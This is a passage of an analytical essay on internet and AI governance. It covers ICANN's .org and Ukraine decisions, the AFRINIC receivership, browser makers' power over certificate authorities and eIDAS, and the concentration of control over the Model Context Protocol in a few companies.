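Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of .ORG* (2020) credits both the protesters and Becerra. Protest alone would probably not have been enough, since ICANN had overridden a similar wave of objections over price limits the year before. This time there was also a consent clause in a contract and a state official with legal power over California charities, including ICANN. Domain Name Wire suggested that the board may have weighed a lawsuit from Ethos against one from Becerra.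 The Empowered Community's new powers played no part because they do not cover ICANN's decisions on individual contracts, and its five groups could only have punished the directors afterwards.

The case is a weaker test of ICANN's financial conflict of interest. ICANN received 25 cents per .org name, or roughly $2.6 million a year, and would have received about the same under either owner, so the deal was easier to refuse than one that affected its income.

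### Ukraine's requests in 2022

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, wrote to ICANN asking for "strict sanctions" in the domain name system. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, he wanted ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, arrange for the security certificates of sites under those domains to be withdrawn, and shut down root servers in Russia. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw Russian address blocks.

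ICANN and RIPE NCC both refused within days. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) quotes him as saying that, for country-code domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that its policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. RIPE NCC's board restated its neutrality in a statement. In *ICANN Response*, Curran (2022) told other network operators that the registry appeared to have reiterated its position on such disputes.

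Marby's larger argument was about trust. He wrote that ICANN exists "to ensure that the Internet works" (quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*), and he warned of devastating effects if it used its coordinating role as a weapon. A single record survives because rival states all rely on it. If ICANN deleted Russia's domains at an enemy's request, however justified, every other government would have to consider whether it might be next, and some would build their own root. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 providing for a national domain name system. Deleting .ru would also have cut off Russians who opposed the war, along with hospitals, banks and independent journalists.

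Some of the requests would not have worked anyway, because ICANN does not issue website certificates and Russian computers could have queried root servers abroad. It seems unlikely that any of them would have hampered the Russian army much.

One can argue against neutrality without defending the whole list. Deciding to leave a record unchanged also has effects, and here it kept state propaganda reachable. The "no authority" defence is also slightly circular, because these organisations' communities write the policies that define their authority. In March 2022, 36 internet policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a middle course in an open letter, reported by Murphy (2022). Experts would draw up a list of sanctioned domains and addresses, and networks could choose to block them, much as they block sources of spam. The registries' records would stay intact, and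 the targets could be as narrow as a military agency's website. Someone would still have to decide who went on the list, so the problem of authority would move to a new committee.

Neutrality was also less complete than the replies to Ukraine implied. Murphy reported that GoDaddy, Namecheap, IONOS and 101domain had all restricted business with Russia, as private companies are free to do. RIPE NCC is in Amsterdam and must obey European sanctions, so it freezes the records of sanctioned holders, who can keep using their addresses but cannot transfer them. The registries' position is better described as a refusal to create sanctions of their own. They were right to refuse Ukraine's specific requests, because granting them would clearly have harmed civilians and the shared record, and the military benefit was doubtful. They also benefited from the change of 2016. If the US government had still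 been authorising changes to the root, Ukraine could have taken its request to Washington, and a refusal would have been a US foreign policy decision.

### How AFRINIC lost its board

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, shows what can happen when a registry uses its power against one holder. Between 2013 and 2016 it allocated four blocks of addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. The blocks contained 6,291,456 addresses of the older type, IPv4, according to *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, a CircleID article by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus. The world has about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and the other registries have mostly run out, so they can be bought, sold and leased. At an illustrative $20 each, Cloud Innovation's addresses would be worth about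 $126 million.

AFRINIC allocates addresses according to need, for a fee that is small compared with their market value. It came to believe that Cloud Innovation was using its addresses for purposes other than those the company had declared, and accused it of serious breaches of contract (AFRINIC, 2022). Much of the company's business is leasing addresses to others. Measurements in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* link it to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses found in use outside the continent. This explains why other African networks care about the dispute, but it does not prove a breach, which depends on what the contract and the policies allowed at the time.

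Lu, in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, argues that a registry should keep accurate records and let holders decide where and how to use their addresses. This argument has some merit, because a registry that can cancel a holder's addresses can destroy its business. The argument is less persuasive coming from a company that received its addresses under a needs-based system. If a registry may never check how addresses are used, the first applicant to exaggerate its needs gets the most addresses.

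AFRINIC revoked Cloud Innovation's membership in July 2021, and the company went to court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is legally based. A judge stopped AFRINIC from reclaiming the addresses. Sookun recalls in *AFRINIC The decision to end Cloud Innovation Ltd's membership* that the litigation also blocked AFRINIC's access to its bank accounts for some months. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* has at least 31 numbered entries for the period up to the end of 2021, though Cloud Innovation did not bring all of the cases.

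The registry then had no one left who could lawfully run it. According to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*, the lawsuits left it unable to elect directors, appoint a chief executive or allocate addresses to its members. On 12 September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius put it into receivership, under a court officer who was to protect its assets and organise an election. AFRINIC appealed, and the court did not restore the order until October 2024, according to the NRO, the joint organisation of the five regional registries. Wilberforce Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that Cloud Innovation argued that AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director, and so defeated an attempt to remove the receiver.

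AFRINIC's troubles had causes beyond one aggressive litigant. Address scarcity had made its records extremely valuable. AFRINIC is also a private company, subject to the same court orders as any other, and it had no arrangement for continuing to operate if elections stopped. The courts did give a member reasonable protection against losing everything before a judge had heard its case, but this also harmed networks in 54 African economies that were not party to the dispute.

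### The disputed election and the position in late 2026

A new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, scheduled a board election at AFRINIC, one of the five regional registries, for 23 June 2025. ICANN and a Tanzanian association of internet providers tried to stop it, partly because the companies registry had listed Cloud Innovation as a full member under company law. That status can include a vote on directors and goes well beyond the "resource membership" of an ordinary address holder. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC’s Governance Turmoil* (2025), the court dismissed both challenges on 19 June and held that ICANN, despite its position at the top of the global numbering system, had no standing.

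After complaints about the voting, Dabee suspended and then annulled the election, and the court gave him until 30 September to hold another, according to ISPA (2025), the South African internet providers' association. In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. The second election, in September, produced eight directors. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of them, according to Briefly. The endorsements gave states a good deal of influence, though not control, over who now runs a registry that is supposed to answer to its members.

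Both sides distrust the process. BTW Media, an outlet sympathetic to Cloud Innovation, describes a court motion alleging nine procedural violations in the rerun. In the CircleID article *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*, Vitus, a critic of Cloud Innovation, questions the receiver's impartiality.

Dabee applied to end the receivership on 8 October 2025, according to his joint statement with the board (AFRINIC, 2025), but he was still acting as receiver a year later. The board has meanwhile drafted a new constitution and hired a chief executive, Mike Silber, whose appointment required the receiver's consent and who starts in January 2027. Some of AFRINIC's ordinary work has resumed, as it held a policy meeting in Cape Town on 18 November 2026 with six proposals on the agenda.

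The fight over membership has also resumed. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, sets out the competing court rulings. An order of 11 June 2025 directed officials to add Cloud Innovation to the register of members, but eight days later the court described the company orally as "simply a resource member". The company reappeared on the public register in an entry dated 9 October 2026, and on 29 October the receiver demanded its removal. Vitus expects the winding-up petition to return to court in February 2027, though no published order fixes the date. According to AFRINIC (2026), the court allowed ICANN to join that case in May, so ICANN will be heard this time.

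### Rules for removing a registry

ICANN could not simply have replaced AFRINIC. The June 2001 policy for recognising regional registries has ten criteria for admitting a registry but no procedure for removing one, as Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* explains. A council of representatives from the five regions has spent the past few years writing a new policy. It submitted a third version in July 2026, which the registries published on 1 September.

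Under the draft, ICANN could withdraw recognition from a registry that had seriously broken the rules, but only after giving it a rehabilitation plan and a chance to recover. At least two-thirds of the other registries, or three of the four, would have to agree. ICANN would have to publish its decision and the supporting documents. If a registry could not provide its services, ICANN and two-thirds of the registries could bring in a temporary operator for up to 90 days. The previous version required unanimity. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* adds that a registry could also request this help itself, and that nobody could amend the rules while a removal was pending. Audits would take place every five years.

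The voting rule protects registries from a hostile or captured ICANN. It also leaves the registries mostly to discipline one another, and any two could save a failing registry, perhaps out of concern for their own future. Ordinary address holders can ask for a compliance review, but at least one of them must first have tried the registry's own procedures.

The draft might not have helped AFRINIC much. AFRINIC's receivership has lasted more than three years, while the draft limits the emergency operator to 90 days. A Mauritian court could still freeze the company's accounts or forbid it to hand over its records. If ICANN recognised a replacement while the old registry kept operating under court protection, network operators might face two conflicting records. The emergency operator would be more useful after a natural disaster or during a short gap in service.

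The draft is not yet in force. In March 2026, the council planned for the registries and ICANN to begin their approval in the last quarter of the year (ASO AC, *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Update*, 2026). Until they finish, the 2001 policy applies, and the court in Mauritius has more power than ICANN over whether AFRINIC survives.

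## Browser makers and website certificates: power through control of access

The security certificates that Ukraine wanted withdrawn from Russian websites in 2022 come from organisations called certificate authorities. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the certificate authorities their software accepts, and one removed from a major list soon has little of value to sell. Browser makers have this de facto authority because almost everyone reaches the web through their software, much as cloud companies have power over customers who need their computers.

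### Certificates and root stores

Encryption is of little use if the computer at the other end of the connection belongs to an impostor. Certificates are meant to rule this out, and they work in four steps.

1. A website's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key on the server and sends the public key to a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain name, for example by asking the operator to publish a particular code on the site.
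3. The authority signs a certificate that links the name to the public key until an expiry date.
4. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the name, the date and the signature, and that the server holds the private key. It then follows the chain of signatures back to the authority's root certificate, which must be on the browser maker's list, known as a root store.

If the root certificate is missing from the browser's list, the visitor sees a full-page warning. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so a careless authority could help a criminal impersonate a bank that has never been its customer. The bank cannot prevent this by choosing a better authority, so somebody has to oversee every authority on the list.

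### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

The security company Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. By January 2015, Symantec accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates. That October, Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported for Google that Symantec had admitted issuing 23 test certificates for five organisations, including Google, without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then searched public certificate logs and found more questionable certificates within a few minutes.

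A second case began on 19 January 2017, when someone reported additional faulty certificates on a public Mozilla mailing list. Symantec had let four outside companies check applications and issue certificates in its name. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, staff at one of them, the Korean company CrossCert, sometimes overrode compliance warnings, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017.

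In March Google proposed that Chrome gradually stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates and limit new ones to nine months. Chrome would also stop displaying their "extended validation" status, which indicates that an authority has checked an organisation's identity as well as its control of a domain. Google wrote that the number of misissued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. In a reply reproduced in Bernoff's *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading". It insisted that the number was 127, denied any harm to consumers and complained that Google had singled it out when all major authorities had made mistakes.

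Both figures have some basis. Mozilla counted 127 confirmed cases, and the four partners had issued roughly 30,000 certificates. Google overstated its case, because nobody had shown that most of these certificates were wrong. But the partners' audits and records were too poor to verify them, and a certificate is of little use if the authority cannot prove that it made the checks.

The process was more open than a private company's decision about a supplier usually is. Mozilla published each alleged fault alongside Symantec's response, and struck out two allegations after Symantec answered them. Google posted its plan on a public forum, where website owners protested about the burden on "innocent bystanders". The other two large browser makers, Microsoft and Apple, did not discuss such changes publicly before making them.

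Google gave site operators more time after the debate. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out the final schedule. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and nearly all the rest starting that October, 19 months after the first proposal. Symantec had already chosen to leave the business, and in August 2017 it agreed to sell its certificate operation to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and about 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares (Symantec, 2017).

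### Entrust, 2024

The faults that led to Entrust's removal were less alarming. In March 2024, after a member of Google's Chrome team alerted it, Entrust discovered that about 26,668 of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its published practices (Mozilla, *CA/Entrust Issues*). It should have revoked them within five days, but by 1 May it had revoked 55 per cent, and it blamed the delay partly on customers' circumstances. Entrust had promised in 2020 to deal with future incidents quickly, and *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces its persistent problems to that year.

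On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates from the end of October, a date it later moved to 12 November. Certificates issued before then would work until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Under Chrome's published policy, a certificate authority must offer users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it on Chrome's list of trusted authorities, and Google concluded that Entrust no longer did.

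Wilkinson (2024), Entrust's chief executive, wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood how it had got there. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes him telling customers that the events had "no security implications". He was probably right about the immediate danger, since a link missing from a certificate does not help anyone impersonate a website. But if an authority cannot replace faulty certificates on time when little is at stake, browser makers have reason to doubt that it would do so if keys were stolen. The removal was therefore defensible even though no attack had taken place.

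Entrust could read Chrome's policy, answer the incident reports and prepare for the cut-off, so the decision was not arbitrary. But Google had wide discretion, because its test weighed value against risk without specifying how many failures were too many. Google also wrote the test, applied it and carried out the penalty, and Entrust could not appeal to an independent body.

### When a browser maker also issues certificates

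Google was starting its own certificate authority when it acted against Symantec, and some users in a forum thread (sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*) wondered whether this was a motive. Others replied that Symantec's failures were enough to explain the action. By 2024, Entrust's customers could move to Google's authority, among others.

Google was also a customer of Symantec. One of the intermediate authorities that issued Google's certificates depended on a Symantec root, and Symantec told Mozilla that by April 2017 only Google and Apple still ran their own authorities under one of Symantec's programmes. Google's final plan exempted a small number of independently run and audited authorities under Symantec's roots, presumably including Google's own. The exemption was technically sound because Symantec's staff and partners did not control what those authorities issued,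 but it should have been handled more openly. In October 2017, a participant in the discussion that Markham (2017) began about Mozilla's timetable was still asking for a list of the authorities under consideration.

None of this shows that Google acted to help its own business. Symantec confirmed that Mozilla's record was accurate, and several browser makers agreed on the plan. Mozilla was also documenting Entrust's failures before Google announced its decision. The conflict of interest would matter more if the evidence were thin and Google stood to gain customers, because outsiders would have to trust its motives.

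### The votes on certificate lifetimes

Browser makers and certificate authorities negotiate common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group with no legal form. Under its *Bylaws*, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities and a majority of those cast by makers of browsers and other software that uses certificates. Abstentions do not count as votes, but more than half of the active members must take part. Each organisation has one vote and must choose one category, so Google cannot vote as both a browser maker and a certificate authority. Anyone may join the discussion as an "Interested Party" but without a vote, so most website operators can only comment.

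On paper, issuers can block the browser makers. Three ballots on the maximum life of a certificate show why this protection is weak.

| Ballot | Maximum life | Issuers: for, against, abstaining | Browser side: for, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | From 825 to 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
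| April 2025 | From 398 to 47 days, in stages | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

After certificate issuers voted down Google's proposal to shorten how long website certificates stay valid, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), Apple imposed the limit on its own. *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020) announced in March that Apple's software would apply it to certificates issued from 1 September. Safari had only about 18 per cent of the browser market, but Helme thought that was enough because few websites could risk turning away iPhone users. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson would have preferred an agreement in the Forum but noted that "the ball is already rolling".

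Mozilla (2020) then said it intended to pursue the limit through its own policy process if the next ballot failed. All the certificate authorities in its programme already planned to comply. The vote therefore largely confirmed a decision that issuers could no longer prevent (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020). HARICA, one of the issuers, voted yes while calling the limit controversial and restating its commitment to industry consensus (*VOTING BEGINS*, 2020).

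Apple also proposed the 2025 change, with endorsements from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Authorities will also have to check domain control more often, since the longest they may reuse a check will fall from 398 days to 10.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) makes a strong security case for shorter certificate lifetimes. A certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, but domains change hands and criminals steal keys. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not always receive the revocation notice in time, whereas they reliably reject expired certificates. Under the 825-day rules, an authority could use an 825-day-old check to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so a site could rely on evidence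 four and a half years old. The new limits will reduce this to 57 days. Shorter lifetimes will also make it easier to replace weak cryptography quickly.

Most of the extra work falls on website operators. Sectigo expects them to renew monthly once the 47-day limit applies, so an organisation with 200 certificates would go from about 200 renewals a year to 2,400. Software can easily handle this on an ordinary web server, but it is harder on old equipment or where staff have lost track of their certificates. SSL Insights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap* points out that even the 200-day limit breaks routines built around annual renewal. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained, called the last step "too drastic" in a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. It feared that some sites would stop using encryption, partly because browsers show a milder warning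 for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate.

Supporters answered some of this by arguing that issuers must already revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, so every operator should be able to install a replacement in a day. They conceded that many operators do not work this way and that it was "functionally impossible" to foresee every effect, so they spread the change over several years. The lack of votes against it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because issuers had learned in 2020 that browser makers could act without them, and some, including DigiCert, sell software for managing renewals.

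### The EU's rule for government-approved certificates

The EU challenged the browser makers' control by revising eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates and display the site owner's identity. Providers approved by national governments issue these certificates, which identify the person or company behind a site. The Internet Governance Project saw the requirement as a shift of power from private companies to EU governments, and argued that the EU had not shown any failing in the existing system.

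Security researchers mainly objected that a government could use an approved provider to issue a false certificate for somebody else's website, then read the traffic. More than 400 scientists and researchers from 33 countries warned of this in a 2023 open letter, quoted in iTnews Asia's *EU row over certificate authority mandates continues*. Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) notes that this had already been attempted in at least two countries. Browser makers could normally respond by no longer trusting the provider, but a near-final draft quoted by The Record barred "any mandatory requirements" beyond those in the regulation. Researchers feared this would stop browsers from enforcing stricter rules of their own.

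*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) describes how supporters of the revision dismissed much of this as disinformation and emphasised the benefits of knowing who runs a website. Supporters also had a reasonable complaint about accountability, because before the revision an American company could shut a European certificate authority out of the market even if a European government had inspected and approved it.

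The final law, in force since May 2024, keeps the duty to recognise qualified certificates and the ban on extra mandatory requirements. It also lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. They must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates and can ask them to end the measures if the certificate keeps its qualified status. An explanatory recital preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic.

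Much depends on what recognising a certificate requires. If browsers can display the owner's identity while still using their own root stores for encryption, the danger of interception is much smaller. If browsers must also accept a qualified certificate as enough to secure a connection, the exception for security concerns becomes crucial, and it looks too narrow for a case like Entrust's. Google removed Entrust because of years of slow and unreliable compliance, and did not cite a breach. A national supervisor might reasonably find that this did not meet the legal test, and a browser would then have to keep accepting an authority that its maker considered unsafe.

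The EU's procedure gives certificate authorities some protection against browser makers, but it does little for the website operators who pay for stricter rules. Competition doesn't help operators much either, because visitors choose the browser and a site has to work in all the popular ones. Browser makers have mostly used their power to make the web safer, and with better evidence than their critics acknowledged. But an operator who thinks a 47-day certificate lifetime is too short cannot vote against the rule or appeal it.

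## The Model Context Protocol: AI developers as protocol stewards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for connecting AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, to outside software. Anthropic wrote it, and employees of Anthropic and a few other large technology companies still decide what goes into it. Most of these companies also sell products that depend on the protocol, a conflict of interest similar to Google's when it judged certificate authorities while running one. MCP is the most widely used protocol of its kind, and the clearest case of frontier developers setting technical standards for AI, as the IETF does for the internet.

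### How an agent uses an outside tool

Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant to move a meeting to a free afternoon. The model behind the assistant can write a reply, but it needs help from other software to see or change a calendar. With MCP, the help comes in four steps.

1. The calendar company publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers a set of actions, or tools, such as finding free times and moving events.
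2. The assistant connects to the server and receives a list of the tools, with a description of what each one does and what information it needs.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the assistant sends the request in MCP's standard format.
4. The server changes the calendar and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

Without a shared format, developers might need a separate connection for every pair of assistant and tool. Ten assistants and 100 tools could require 1,000 connections. With MCP, each assistant and each tool has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. As with internet protocols, each new adopter gives others more reason to join.

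### From Anthropic's release to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. It became more than one company's format in March 2025, when OpenAI, a direct competitor, began to support it across its products. IBM and Google released their own agent protocols that spring, mainly for communication between agents.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects (software that anyone may read, copy and change). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The fund's first projects were MCP, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google's Agent2Agent protocol joined in August 2026.

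The project's donation notice, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the official toolkits and 10,000 active servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026 and add that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of host computers.

One server count covers active servers and the other covers potential ones, so together they do not show sevenfold growth in a few months. The comparison with the internet also favors MCP, since an MCP server can be a short program on an existing computer, while an early internet host was a whole machine. Download counts usually include automated downloads. Better evidence of MCP's importance is that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support it, which gives any company that wants its software to work with the main assistants a strong reason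 to support it too.

The donation changed little about who writes the protocol. The foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to the notice. MCP's lead and core maintainers, eight people in all, therefore hold power over the protocol.

### Two leaders for life

Anyone can report a problem with MCP or join its public discussions. To submit changes directly to the specification, a person must first become a "member", which takes two or three months of regular contributions and the support of existing participants. Maintainers rank above members and look after particular components. Six core maintainers vote on changes to the specification and meet every two weeks.

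Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are at the top of the Model Context Protocol's governance structure. The governance rules describe their role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a phrase common in open-source software. Either one alone can veto any decision by the other maintainers and appoint or remove core maintainers.

Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. Soria Parra has led the project since before the donation, and Delimarsky joined him in April 2026, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Delimarsky was well qualified, having worked at Microsoft and helped write MCP's rules on access to restricted servers. But the succession rules let the remaining lead choose a replacement, which makes it easy for one company to keep both posts. The same blog post announced that Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, was joining the core maintainers.

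Under MCP's published rules, companies have no seats. Maintainers take part as individuals, as engineers do at the IETF, and must put the project ahead of their employer's interests. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side. But those rules do not limit how many maintainers one company may employ, whereas the IETF allows only two people per employer on the committee that picks its leaders. At least three of MCP's eight leaders work for Anthropic, and Bucknall and colleagues found that the rest work for the other large companies that dominate the foundation.

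It would be very hard to remove a lead maintainer against their will. Under the Model Context Protocol role definitions, anyone may lose a role for misconduct or inactivity, "following appropriate review", but the text does not specify who would review a lead. Core maintainers, whom a lead can dismiss, cannot dismiss a lead for bad decisions. They can declare a lead unable to serve if the lead cannot give notice.

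Changing the governance rules is almost as hard. Only a lead can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. There are eight core maintainers, including the two leads, so an amendment needs six votes. If both leads vote for it, they need four of the other six. The Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must then agree. Because the leads cannot pass an amendment by themselves, Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate their power when they write that only two people can decide to make the project more accountable. Other participants can propose changes to the role definitions, which include the life term, through the ordinary process for changing MCP, but either lead could veto the result.

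Outsiders get at least five days to comment on an amendment. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the rule, its drafters considered 30 days but thought that was too long, since five days would allow for at least one meeting of the core maintainers. That reasoning is weak, because a five-day window can open and close between two fortnightly meetings. Five days also gives a volunteer with a full-time job little time to read a proposal and organise opposition.

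### Eight companies and nine board seats

The foundation sells membership in tiers. The eight platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each appoints one person to the board. The charter allows no more than eight, so the Agentic AI Foundation lists the $350,000 platinum tier as "Not Available". Gold members pay $200,000 each and together elect one director. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and have no seat. Universities, charities and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote. (Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay more.)

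Platinum members therefore hold eight of the nine seats. If every director votes and a simple majority decides, the gold members' director can change the result only when the platinum members split four to four.

The gold members probably pay more in total than the platinum members. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members in February 2026, and Shopify, whose employee Zhong Wu already held the gold seat, brings the total to at least 19. At the listed prices, 19 gold memberships cost $3.8 million and eight platinum ones cost $2.8 million. The founders therefore control the board because they joined first, since no other company can now buy the same influence.

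The foundation also has a three-year "startup period", during which platinum members that contributed projects can veto charter changes, new policies, additional platinum seats and new projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. If the period began with the launch, it will end in December 2028.

A separate technical committee reviews projects that want to join, and platinum members hold all eight of its seats. An Anthropic employee chairs it and a Microsoft employee is co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of members. The chair is also one of MCP's lead maintainers, and the co-chair is a core maintainer. A third person sits on the committee, the board and MCP's core group. Because the same people help run both the foundation and MCP, the foundation's promise not to direct MCP does little to separate them.

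Nalley (2026), the board's new chair and an AWS employee, defended the arrangement in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. He pointed out that the technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch them, and that members of every tier may join the foundation's seven working groups. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* shows that people from Cisco, Diagrid and Shopify, which are not platinum members, lead some of these groups. This gives companies below the platinum tier a real chance to shape proposals, but the platinum members decide what happens to those proposals.

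### How similar foundations share power

Two other funds hosted by the Linux Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation, also give every platinum member a board seat, but they reserve more seats for everyone else. The CNCF oversees software for running applications across many computers, including Kubernetes, and the PyTorch Foundation oversees a popular toolkit for building AI models. The table applies each foundation's rules, as Bucknall and colleagues report them, to a membership like the Agentic AI Foundation's, with eight platinum, 19 gold and 79 silver members.

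| Board seats | Agentic AI Foundation's rules | CNCF's rules | PyTorch Foundation's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gold members | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Silver members | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Others, such as project developers | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| Platinum share | 89% | 44% | 42% |

Under either of the other sets of rules, the eight companies would lose their guaranteed majority. The actual shares will differ because the CNCF and PyTorch boards have different numbers of members and neither foundation limits how many companies can become platinum members. Some of the "other" seats might also go to employees of platinum members.

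The CNCF also gives a formal role to organisations that use its software without selling it. They elect two members of its main technical committee and have their own advisory body. In AI, the equivalent might be a hospital that relies on agents but does not sell them. The Agentic AI Foundation has no such category for users. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality among its values and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, while the Agentic AI Foundation's charter has no section on values and no policy on conflicts of interest.

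Individual projects also differ. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Like MCP, PyTorch has a leader for life, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that many small design choices, most unremarkable on their own, together concentrate authority over MCP in a few companies and their employees. They worry that the leads could favour their employer's models, block features that help a competitor or put off costly security work, but they do not claim that anyone has done so. They also do not judge whether MCP's decisions have been good for users, so their criticism concerns input and throughput legitimacy, not output legitimacy.

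Some evidence suggests that the results have been good. In January 2026 the project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley attributes this cooperation to the foundation's neutrality. That may be partly right, but OpenAI adopted MCP nine months before the foundation existed, while Anthropic still owned the project. The founders also let in Google's Agent2Agent protocol, although three of them could have vetoed it.

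### The security dispute of April 2026

In April 2026, OX Security reported a weakness in how applications start MCP servers on a user's own computer. The official toolkits contained the behaviour, so every server built with them inherited it. One proposed fix was to change the protocol so that applications would start only verified servers. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that an application's settings are trustworthy, so the application's developer is responsible for protecting them. An update to MCP's security policy then stated this position more clearly.

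Both sides had reasonable arguments. If the toolkits are unsafe by default, thousands of developers must each add their own protection, and some will get it wrong or never hear of the problem. But the remedy would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server developers would have had to publish new descriptions of their servers, and application developers to enforce the check. Software also has to trust something, and many engineers would agree that an application should protect its own settings.

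The dispute shows that when the maintainers decide where the protocol's responsibility ends, they also decide who has to handle security. A critic can publish a report, as OX Security did, or propose a change, but the proposal goes to the same maintainers, and no independent body can overrule them. An IETF chair can also reject an objection, but the objector can appeal, and the community can remove the IETF's leaders. Anthropic was still the one to respond, four months after it had given the protocol away.

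The decision fit the project's general approach, which leaves much of the security work to developers and users. The specification requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand all data access". MCP's official catalogue of servers does not yet scan their code, a feature deferred to a later version. One unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Very few users could have detected that, however carefully they read the consent screen.

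### Three defences of concentrated control

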